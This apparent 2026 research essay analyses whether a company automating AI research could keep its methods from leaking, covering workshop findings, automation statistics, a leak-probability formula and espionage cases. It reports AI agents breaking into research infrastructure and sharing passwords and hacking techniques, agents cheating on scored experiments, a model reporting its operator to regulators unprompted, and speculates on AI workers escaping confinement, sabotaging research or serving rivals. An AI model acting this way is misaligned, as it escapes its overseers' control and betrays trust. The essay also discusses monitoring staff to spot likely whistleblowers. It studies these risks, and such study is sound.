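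It is less certain that AI can take over the research at all. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. One employee of a leading company said he had used AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Participants agreed that the companies were already using their best models to build better ones. Those with strong views about the future tended to expect either rapid progress towards very high levels of automation or a plateau well short of that.

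Each new generation of models has taken on tasks that previously needed people, so AI's contribution to the research is growing. But the argument depends on AI systems eventually doing nearly all of it, and this trend alone doesn't show that they will. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works.

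### Workers that cannot leave

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues, under the heading "Three can keep a secret if two are AIs", that AI systems doing research would be much better at keeping secrets than the people they replace. It describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret military project in North Korea. He can't leave the site until the project ends, perhaps for several years. He takes frequent lie-detector tests, the project's leaders listen to his conversations with colleagues, and a special team studies everything he writes for signs of betrayal. He suspects that the news he hears about other parts of the project is false.

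The example is hypothetical, and the author does not claim to know how North Korea runs such projects. But many autocracies would presumably be glad to work this way if it were affordable and did not make their scientists much less productive. The author expects the same measures to be fairly cheap with AI workers. A developer can keep an AI system at its workplace, question it much more invasively than it could question a person, record everything it does and erase its memory. The system will also do unpleasant work, and it has no legal rights to prevent any of this.

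A developer can store and inspect everything that goes into an AI system, happens inside it and comes out, but the author cautions that this doesn't mean anyone understands what the system is thinking. The author adds that a developer can count on an AI worker to do a task only if the developer can check that the work is genuine. The claim about confinement describes the systems of 2025, and more capable ones may be harder to contain. If AI workers could escape, or were secretly loyal to somebody else, a monopolist that replaced its human staff with them would still have untrustworthy insiders.

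Memory erasure may be the most valuable of these features because it could remove much of the inefficiency that compartmentation causes. Groves had to keep facts from his scientists because they could not unlearn them afterwards. A monopolist could show an AI worker everything relevant to a problem, save the solution, and then erase the worker's memory of the rest.

Erasing an AI worker's memory of a project would also erase what it learned about what went wrong, which is the kind of experience that made Slater so useful to Moses Brown. A monopolist that wants to keep this experience has to store it in written records or model weights, and then guard them. So memory erasure helps most with facts that a worker needs briefly, and less with the know-how that a research programme builds up over years.

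A monopolist could also test AI workers for loyalty in ways that no employer can test people. For AI systems that enforce a constitution, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests storing copies of the original system's weights and running it again later to check that its successors still have the same goals. A monopolist could do the same with its AI researchers, though the check would be only as reliable as the original system.

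AI could also help control the remaining people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests using it to monitor all computer use inside a company and to identify likely whistleblowers, so that managers can keep them off sensitive projects. Employees could work with AI assistants that have more information than they do. An assistant could reveal a particular secret when a task required it, while the employee still knew little about how far the company had got.

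AI would make it harder for a spy to meet a source outside the office. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) expects AI to search camera footage, audio recordings and travel patterns for signs of espionage, work that used to take teams of watchers. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, still thinks human spying will become more important, partly because AI will produce so many convincing fakes that intelligence agencies will need trusted sources to help sort out what is true.

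But Mulligan assumes that people will "retain some access to information of intelligence value", and fully AI-run research would take most of that access away, so even a trusted source would have little to tell a spy. His case is much stronger while people still do much of the research, especially since he thinks many of them feel conflicted about working on AI, which may make some easier to recruit.

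### Could a monopolist hide a project this large?

A project with very few human researchers would still need enormous data centres. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* shows a satellite image of a Stargate data centre under construction, with a football field marked for scale. But it argues that companies would build most of the capacity before their AI systems started to improve AI very rapidly. A data centre running AI researchers also looks much like one answering customers' questions from the outside.

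Outsiders could tell that a company had far more computing power than its public models required only if they knew how heavily customers used those models and how much computing power each one took to run. The company could keep both figures private. It could also use distillation to make public models that needed less computing power, which would free more of its chips for research.

The atomic bomb project was also hard to hide at Hanford, where housing thousands of workers caused resentment in nearby towns. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in the state of Washington. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, censors had the story withdrawn before it spread widely. Anyone who did read it would have learned only that the army was building something huge. Large data centres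 would be just as hard to hide, and a rival that saw them might well decide to build its own, but it would not learn from them how to make a better model.

Funding is a more serious difficulty, because investors normally want to see users and revenue. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* guesses that a secret project might cost from $70 million to $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have paid for projects on that scale before. The Gorgon gas project in Australia cost $54 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But these examples reach only about the middle of the main range, and investors in a secret project may know less about what they are buying than investors in a gas field do. The company could raise more by selling weaker models, or by giving a few very profitable customers, such as trading firms, limited access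 to better ones, but that would give rivals a product to study.

A government could pay for the project itself. Some politicians would have to know about it, but few of them could teach a rival how to do the research. Groves paid for the Manhattan Project from general army funds until it needed at least $600 million for a single year. The War Department then briefed seven leaders of Congress, and in 1945 it showed five members of the House Appropriations Committee around the plants in Tennessee. They learned what the money was for, but could hardly have told anyone how to build the bomb.

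A monopolist could find it harder to give up customers if training a better model requires seeing how people use the current one. It would then have to keep releasing fairly recent models. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* says little about this, beyond predicting that companies will care less about consumers once their best models are more useful for research. It also points out that a popular product helps a company recruit staff. A company that no longer needs to hire many researchers would have one less reason to be open.

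Foreign intelligence agencies, particularly Chinese ones, might discover the project anyway. The post calls this a reasonable objection but gives no specific reply. The best available reply is that an agency can know about a project without being able to copy it, and it might not even know very much. Toner and colleagues warn that a huge acceleration of AI research could happen "in secret inside AI companies", with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. At the start of 2026, almost all the evidence outsiders had about how far AI companies had automated their research came from what the companies chose to publish.

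Dismissing hundreds of researchers at once would look suspicious and send many of them to competitors. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests moving them to teams outside the secret work instead, or presenting any dismissals as an efficiency drive. Either way, the researchers would still know the methods the monopolist was using when they lost access, and a rival that hired them would learn those methods. How long the methods stayed useful would depend on how quickly the AI workers improved on them.

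### What would still leak?

The famous historical cases largely support the claims that secrets leaked mainly through people and that monopolists kept those people because they needed them. The claims are less true of ordinary industry, where the managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated their own independent research above hiring a competitor's staff. Experts disagree about the forecast that AI systems will be able to do nearly all the research. A developer can already record an AI worker's activity and erase its memory, but it is not yet known whether such controls will keep working on much more capable systems without much harm to the research.

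Even if all four premises are true, the monopolist can dismiss everyone only if it needed people solely for research. It may still want some of them to run the data centres, raise money or decide what the AI systems should work on, and each of those people could still leak the technology.

If a monopolist could do without human researchers, its technology would no longer leak through researchers who leave or talk. The monopolist already controls what it publishes, and it could stop publishing more easily without researchers who wanted to make a name for themselves. Espionage would be only partly prevented, because a foreign agency would have no researchers to recruit but could still break into the computer network and copy the model weights. Rivals could also still study released products for as long as the monopolist sold them, or make the same discoveries themselves, perhaps with AI researchers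 of their own.

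## Which people would AI-run research still need?

For now, a monopolist would still need human researchers. At the leading AI companies, AI systems write most of the code and run many of the experiments, but people still choose the goals and decide which results to trust. Even if AI took over those decisions, people would still have to guard and repair the computers, supply them with chips and electricity, and answer to a government. Only some of these people would know enough to tell a rival how to build a better model.

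### How much of the research AI does now

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In March the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic suspects is somewhat high.

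The models themselves have not improved four times as fast. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, but a gap between them would make sense if shortages of computing power or human attention were slowing the work.

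In mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated researcher that would still work under human supervision. So far, high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

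Outside tests give similar results. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can improve a small open model in ten hours on one chip. One leading model scored 9.9% in September 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 468* that a system from the start-up Intology had reached 44.7% by August 2026. The human score is 51.1%, and Clark expected AI to pass it before the end of the year. But a model can do well on a well-defined task without being a good employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff, although two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

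The companies show little sign yet of wanting fewer researchers. They were still competing for senior people in June, when Google lost Jumper and Shazeer. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

### Doing research and judging it

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with experienced people on a narrow kind of research, training small models out of bad behaviour. It covered ten behaviours, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests.

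For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, got a score and tried again. The score combined three to five public tests, each measuring how far the method moved the model from its untrained score towards a perfect one. A method that made no progress on any one of the tests scored zero overall. The agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers, and methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

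The human competitors were 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, and tested them in the same way. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 that did not. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

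The contest favored the agents, which could learn from roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how they scored. The best of that many noisy scores is also bound to be a little inflated. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. But the top AI methods also beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a test that the agents never saw, so luck can't explain the whole result. A monopolist would not care whether the contest was fair, as long as 150 attempts cost little.

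People still decided which failures to study and how to measure success. They also had to stop the agents from cheating, which Chen and colleagues detected in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic divided the work similarly in an earlier experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Its agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

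Models do much worse when they have to judge an idea without trying it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers rated the proposals alone, then revised their ratings after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. A model had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Almost all the models' scores were too low to distinguish from guessing.

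The models that scored close to guessing included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking means little. Still, being good at carrying out tasks does not seem to give a model this kind of judgment.

The humans' judgment was not very reliable either. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53%. *TASTE* also tests whether a model shares their preferences, not whether the research would have worked. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a standard closer to real research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the study compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified the right topics and general methods, but rarely the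 concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the published work, most of all on their chances of success.

This kind of judgment matters most when experiments are expensive. The agents that Chen and colleagues built could test bad ideas without losing much because a trial took half an hour. Nobody can try 150 ways of training a company's largest model, so someone has to choose which ones to try.

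Models are getting better at smaller choices. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model made a better suggestion than the researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So models can often suggest a better next step when a researcher has chosen badly, but a company would still lose something by replacing a good researcher whose work is going well.

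### Who knows the methods, and who touches the machines?

An insider who knows the methods can tell a rival how to train a better model, or save it from repeating an expensive failure. Someone who only handles the machines could not explain the research, but can report where the machines are and how many there are, and might let a thief in. Most jobs that would survive the automation of research fall between these extremes.

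| Role | What the person could give away | What AI or robots would have to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals and judging results | Methods that work, ideas that failed, plans for the next model | Research judgment, and checks on results that no person has to read |
| Security staff | Passwords, weak points, anything they read in the AI workers' records | Watching and restraining the AI workers without human help |
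| Data-centre technicians | Number and layout of the chips, physical access to them | Installation and repairs |
| Chip designers and suppliers | Size of orders, and hints about the model if the chips are custom-made | Chip design and a large manufacturing industry |
| Power and construction workers | Location, size and electricity use | Building and maintenance work |
| Executives | How far ahead the monopolist is, what it plans, who knows what | Nearly all management, leaving only the owner or ruler |
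| Officials who supervise or protect the project | What the models can do, accidents, defences against spies | Inspection and counter-espionage, if a government would trust AI with them |

The people who choose goals and judge results are the most dangerous to lose, and today's AI is worst at replacing them. A monopolist could show them less, for example by telling a research director that one method beat another but not how either worked. But a director who can't look inside the work also can't tell a real improvement from a trick like those some of the agents tried in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

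Checking code causes the same difficulty, because reviewers have to read the very code a rival would want. Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service, leaving the rest for other safeguards to find.

Some researchers may lose their understanding of the work while they are still doing it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A rival that hired such a person would learn less than it hoped, although someone who still has access to the company's systems could look up what they didn't understand.

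AI-run research could require more security staff, who may see nearly all of the research even though they don't need to understand it. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had broken into its research infrastructure. According to Clark, the agents had been using a store for software files as a message board, where they shared passwords and hacking techniques. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which the agents trained and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Investigating such a break-in means reading what the agents wrote and finding out what they could reach. A monopolist could give that job to other AI systems only if it trusted them more than the agents being watched.

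Technicians, electricians and builders are harder to replace, because their work is physical and Anthropic expects robots to come after automated research. But these workers know much less. In the atomic bomb project, an engineer like McNutt could give away something valuable because the design of the Oak Ridge plant was one of the secrets. A data centre is a more ordinary building, filled mostly with equipment that other companies can buy. The main danger from its technicians is that they can physically reach the machines that hold the weights.

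The people who supply chips pose a different problem because they usually work for other companies. They are loyal to their employer, which may well also sell chips to the monopolist's rivals. A supplier that helps design a chip for a particular kind of model could learn something about that model and use it in its next product without stealing anything. To remove this risk, a monopolist would have to design and make its own chips, which would require factories and very specialised machinery even if it had AI engineers.

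AI can't entirely replace executives, because someone has to own or rule the monopoly. They may know few technical details, but they can usually ask for them. Officials are easier to keep away from the methods. When the War Department briefed members of Congress on the atomic bomb, they learned its purpose and cost. An inspector of an AI project might similarly need only to test the finished models. But an inspector who wanted to know whether the AI workers were secretly sabotaging the research would have to look at the research itself. Anthropic expects that if AI systems ever design their own successors, most of the human effort will move into oversight and verification. So even a fully automated laboratory might employ quite a few people to understand what it was doing.

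### More insiders before fewer

If automation makes research staffs grow at first, the growth could last a long time. In *AI and the Research Team*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) builds a simple model of a laboratory in which a leader supplies judgment and everyone else carries out tasks. When AI takes over some tasks, the laboratory needs fewer people for each piece of work, but each piece also becomes cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more work. Fourie proves that the team can grow and then shrink as AI improves, but that its size can change direction only once.

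The turning point depends on two numbers. One is β, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well output keeps up when the same leader directs more and more work. The other is r, the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of having a person do it. If AI can eventually do every task, the team is largest when AI's share of the tasks reaches

s* = (β − r) / (β(1 − r)).

If r is greater than or equal to β, AI is too expensive to make the team grow, so the team only shrinks. Fourie doesn't know the true values, so he draws them at random from plausible ranges. The turning point has a median of 91% automation and falls between 75% and 97% in nine out of ten draws.

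With his benchmark values, β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, his equations give the following sizes, relative to a laboratory without AI:

| Share of tasks done by AI | Work the laboratory takes on | People, besides the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 99.7% | 296 | 0.9 |

A monopolist in this position would have more insiders than it started with until AI did more than 99.6% of the tasks. If 1% of the tasks always needed a person, the team would never shrink below about two and a half times its original size.

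These numbers are probably far too high for an AI company, because they assume that the laboratory can expand its work almost without limit at fixed prices, whereas a real one would run out of chips. If it could take on only five times as much work, its staff would peak at a little over twice the original number, when AI did about half the tasks. The staff would return to its original size at 80% automation and fall to half that size at 90%. The rise in insiders would therefore be smaller and end much sooner.

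Fourie has no direct evidence for the rise yet. He followed 2,279 lead researchers across many sciences and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper up to the end of 2025, which he attributes to researchers having only just begun to use AI agents. For a field in which AI could do everything, he expects team size to peak in early 2027 if researchers adopt each new ability at once, and in mid-2028 if they take longer. If the share of tasks they hand over is capped somewhere between 80% and 100%, there is only about an even chance that team size peaks at all. AI research is not among the seven fields he expects to peak first, though he ranks fields by how much physical work their papers involve, which is a crude guide to what AI can't do.

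During the transition, each insider may also know more than a researcher used to. Anthropic finds that its people are covering a broader range of work. Someone directing agents across five projects can tell a rival more than someone writing code for one.

On the other hand, people may learn less from their colleagues. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the sessions where other teams help fix broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them, because agents are good at fixing such problems. An Anthropic employee regretted that asking Claude for small favours had replaced asking other people. Know-how spreads inside a company through these conversations, so losing them has some of the effect of Groves's compartmentation, though nobody ordered it. That protection is weak if the agents will answer questions about every project, since a spy could ask them.

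A monopolist that cared more about secrecy than speed could choose not to grow. In Fourie's model, a laboratory that kept doing the same amount of work would need only a fifth of its staff once AI did 80% of the tasks. A competitor that used the same AI to do five times as much work would keep all its staff, along with the risk that they leak, and produce about 2.6 times as much.

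## How much does a smaller staff lower the risk of a leak?

A monopolist that automated nearly all its research might have only a few dozen insiders, but any one of them could still leak the technology. How much the smaller staff would lower the risk depends on how likely each person is to leak, which nobody knows well.

### The basic formula

Suppose that each insider has the same probability p of leaking in any year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One insider then keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p. For N insiders to keep it for T years, this has to happen NT times in a row, so the probability of at least one leak is

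1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

If p is 0.1%, one insider in a thousand leaks in an average year. Over five years, a monopolist with 3,000 insiders should expect about 15 leaks and is practically certain to have at least one. With 30 insiders, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%, and with five it is about 2.5%.

But rivals would react to the smaller staff. A spy agency that had spread its efforts over thousands of people could concentrate on the 30 who remained. If that raised each insider's yearly chance of leaking to 1%, the chance of a leak over five years would be 78%, the same as with 300 insiders at the original rate.

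| Insiders | Chance of a leak in five years, p = 0.1% | The same, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 14% | 78% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 22% |

Even in the bad case, dismissing people delays the first leak. If N insiders each have a yearly chance p of leaking, the average wait for the first leak is roughly 1/(Np) years. That is four months for 3,000 insiders at 0.1% and a little over three years for 30 insiders at 1%. A monopolist whose AI workers make last year's methods obsolete may need to keep each secret for only a year, and the chance that at least one of those 30 people leaks within a year is 26%.

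### Estimating p from secrets that came out

The best-known estimate of p comes from the physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that conspiracies such as a faked Moon landing would have needed too many people to stay secret. He used three real secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, which left black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, he estimated how many people were involved and how long the secret lasted. He then assumed that the chance of a leak within that time was at least 50%, and solved for p.

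For PRISM, which involved 30,000 people over six years, p was about 4 in a million per year. It was almost the same for Tuskegee, which involved 6,700 people over 25 years. For the FBI case, which involved 500 people over six years, p was about 245 in a million, or about 60 times as high.

The lowest of these figures is so low because Grimes counted many people who didn't know the secret. The 30,000 were the agency's entire staff, and the 6,700 were the modern officer corps of the whole US Public Health Service. He admits that both numbers are too high, and chose them to give conspirators every advantage. That suits an argument against conspiracy theories, but it would be reckless for a monopolist to rely on the resulting figure when deciding how many people to trust. The figure implies only a 6% chance of a leak among 3,000 insiders in five years, so the monopolist would see little need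 to dismiss anyone.

The FBI case shows the effect of the headcount most clearly. Grimes counted 500 forensic staff because the scandal went beyond hair analysis, its best-known part, which involved only 28 agents. With 28 people instead of 500, his method gives a p of about 0.4% a year, roughly a thousand times his lowest estimate. At that rate, a group of 30 insiders would have a 48% chance of a leak within five years.

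Grimes concedes that p may instead be too high, because he used only secrets that came out. Commenters on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, raised the same problem and gave Bletchley Park as a counterexample. About 10,000 people worked there, and the public heard nothing for almost 30 years. Grimes's lowest p gives about a 70% chance that the secret would have come out by then, so its survival isn't very surprising, but his FBI figure would make its survival almost impossible. Cairncross had leaked to Moscow long before the public found out, though.

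The journal later published a correction to the paper. The original equations have at least two flaws. They treat the probability of a leak in a given year as if it were the average number of leaks, so even a million conspirators would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Also, when a group shrinks, the calculated chance that its secret has come out rises and then falls, although people can't unlearn a secret. Neither flaw makes much difference for a small group of constant size, and the headcounts matter far more.

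Known spies made up less than one in a thousand of the atomic bomb project's employees over about three years. This gives another rough estimate for p of below about 0.03% a year, not counting undetected spies. The 0.1% in the example above is therefore a reasonable guess, but the true value could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### Warning the public

Whistleblowers exposed all three of the secrets Grimes studied because they thought their employers were doing wrong, so his p is the probability that someone will warn the public. A monopolist worried about rivals needs to know the probability that someone will give them a method, and the people who would do that may be quite different from whistleblowers.

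Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 were warnings of this sort. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Both men publicly criticized the companies without revealing how to train a better model.

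A rival can still learn something from a warning, such as how far a company thinks it has got. A researcher who resigns in protest also keeps what he knows and may take another job. But someone who leaves because a company is developing AI recklessly seems less likely than most to help a competitor go faster. Counting such resignations as leaks would overstate p for a monopolist that cared only about its lead.

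### How p changes as the staff shrinks

Dismissing people may make those who remain more likely to leak. Grimes expected that removing conspirators quickly would cause panic and disunity among the rest. In one of his examples, the group halves every five years while each remaining member's p doubles. The two changes cancel out, so the group's yearly risk of a leak stays the same. He had no data on how strong the effect is. To cancel out a cut from 3,000 insiders to 30, p would have to rise from 0.1% to 10%, which means about three of the 30 would leak every year.

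The same thing would happen if a rival had a fixed budget for recruiting spies and could double its chance of recruiting someone by spending twice as much on them. Doubling the spending probably wouldn't help that much. Moscow approached Oppenheimer more than once and failed to recruit him, and a hundred approaches to the same few people would be hard to hide. Some leakers also volunteer. Hall sought out a Soviet officer himself, and a monopolist with a hundredth of the staff should have about a hundredth as many volunteers like him. So the risk from volunteers falls in proportion to staff size, while the risk from recruitment falls more slowly and might hardly fall at all.

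A monopolist should be able to screen 30 insiders far more thoroughly than 3,000, and would try to keep the people it trusted most. If this cut p to 0.01%, the chance of a leak over five years would be 1.5%. But the monopolist would be keeping these people mainly because its AI systems couldn't replace them, so it might have to overlook a doubtful background check, as Groves did with Oppenheimer.

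Perhaps only 100 of the 3,000 insiders understand the methods well enough to help a rival. If p is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them leaks within five years is 39%. If the monopolist dismisses everyone except 30 of these experts, the chance falls to 14%. That reduction is worthwhile, but it looked much larger when the formula treated the other 2,900 employees as equally dangerous.

The formula is also wrong when people leak for shared reasons. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, but they had similar politics. A bad decision by management could also turn many employees against a company at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole staff is completely loyal and a 50% chance that each person has a p of 0.2%. The average p is still 0.1%. With 3,000 insiders, the chance of a leak over five years is 50%, because half of such organisations never have one. With 30 insiders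 it is 13%, almost the same as before. Dismissing 99% of the staff therefore cuts the risk to about a quarter of its original level, compared with a seventh under the simple formula.

Finally, each leak may do more damage. If each remaining insider knows more of the research, a rival can afford to offer that person more. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a single conversation in a leading laboratory's boardroom could save a rival years of research and billions of dollars. That is speculation, but if a rival believed it, they could pay a spy far more than any salary. States already bribe insiders for much less valuable information. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter manager, who handled media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, over a scheme in which he took bribes to pass information about users to Saudi Arabia, according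 to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty*.

A rival that can't bribe an insider may threaten one. Anthropic warned in the documents for its November 2026 stock market listing that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on people after they join the company. A monopolist could protect the families of 30 employees more easily than those of 3,000, but a rival could also more easily work out whom to threaten.

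### Insiders at today's AI companies

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, while he was still working at Google.

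The documents Ding stole described Google's chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They would help a rival build computing systems for training AI models. Automating the research would not prevent such a theft as long as people still designed the chips. The verdict establishes the theft, but not that a rival ever built anything with the secrets.

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, on 9 October 2026, and his case has not reached a verdict. *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room they say he had no authority to enter. Leavy describes the device as a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper.

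Prosecutors have since made broader allegations. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that they accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential documents. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes their statement that his computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September, many of which may discuss trade secrets. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports a claim that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project.

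The only charge so far is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan's lawyers say prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors say they are still investigating and may bring more serious charges.

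If the allegation about the recorder is true, an employee with no access to the executives' meetings nearly gained it with a very cheap device. A monopolist would then have to treat everyone who could enter the building as a possible source of leaks, including cleaners and technicians, and not only the people it had trusted with its secrets. AI-run research would help to the extent that it reduced the number of people in the building. It would also reduce the number of conversations worth recording, although the few humans still in charge would presumably continue to meet.

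The companies have started to treat their own employees as a possible threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. According to Anthropic's listing documents, people using false identities have applied for jobs there.

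Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how well these measures work. In August 2025, more than a year before the alleged bugging, OpenAI hired an FBI veteran of almost 24 years to run its corporate security. But its security staff did find the recorder, so an employee planning something similar would now have more reason to expect discovery. Walls and turnstiles may also slow the research, as critics said Groves's compartmentation did.

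The public cases are presumably only some of the real ones. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) reports that Coxon claimed on a podcast to be "90 percent" certain that China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. This is one former employee's opinion, but it is less extreme than it sounds. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, a rate of only about one spy per 4,300 employees would give a 90% chance of at least one spy.

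### The people at the top

A monopolist's leaders are insiders too, and the hardest ones to screen, since they usually control the screening.

Leaders of AI companies have fallen out before. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to go. The board reinstated him within five days. If it had refused, most of what OpenAI's employees knew could have moved to Microsoft in about a week, without any spying.

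Even the people closest to a ruler can give away his secrets. Hussein Kamel had married Saddam Hussein's daughter and run Iraq's weapons programmes, so few employees could have seemed more loyal or had more to reveal. In August 1995, after a family feud, he fled to Jordan and told United Nations inspectors about the programmes.

Even loyal leaders retire, die or lose power, and their successors have to learn the secrets. If a monopolist has 30 sensitive posts and each changes hands once over five years, 60 people will have learned its secrets, though what the first 30 know will be partly out of date. The monopolist can keep people in their posts for longer, but then it depends even more on each of them.

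## Could the AI workers themselves leak?

A monopolist that trusted only 30 people would have to trust its AI workers with nearly all the other work. Thousands of copies would read the training methods, the failed experiments and the plans for the next model, and any copy that could send a message outside could leak them. Replacing the researchers with AI may only shift the risk of disloyalty from people to machines. An AI worker might leak because it objected to what the monopolist was doing, because it had its own aim, or because someone had secretly trained it to serve a rival.

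### Refusing and reporting

Developers train their models to avoid harm, and models trained this way sometimes act against their operators. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* describes a 2025 test in which Claude 4 found fraudulent data and reported it in writing to the US Food and Drug Administration, copying the news organisation ProPublica. Anthropic had not programmed it to report misconduct.

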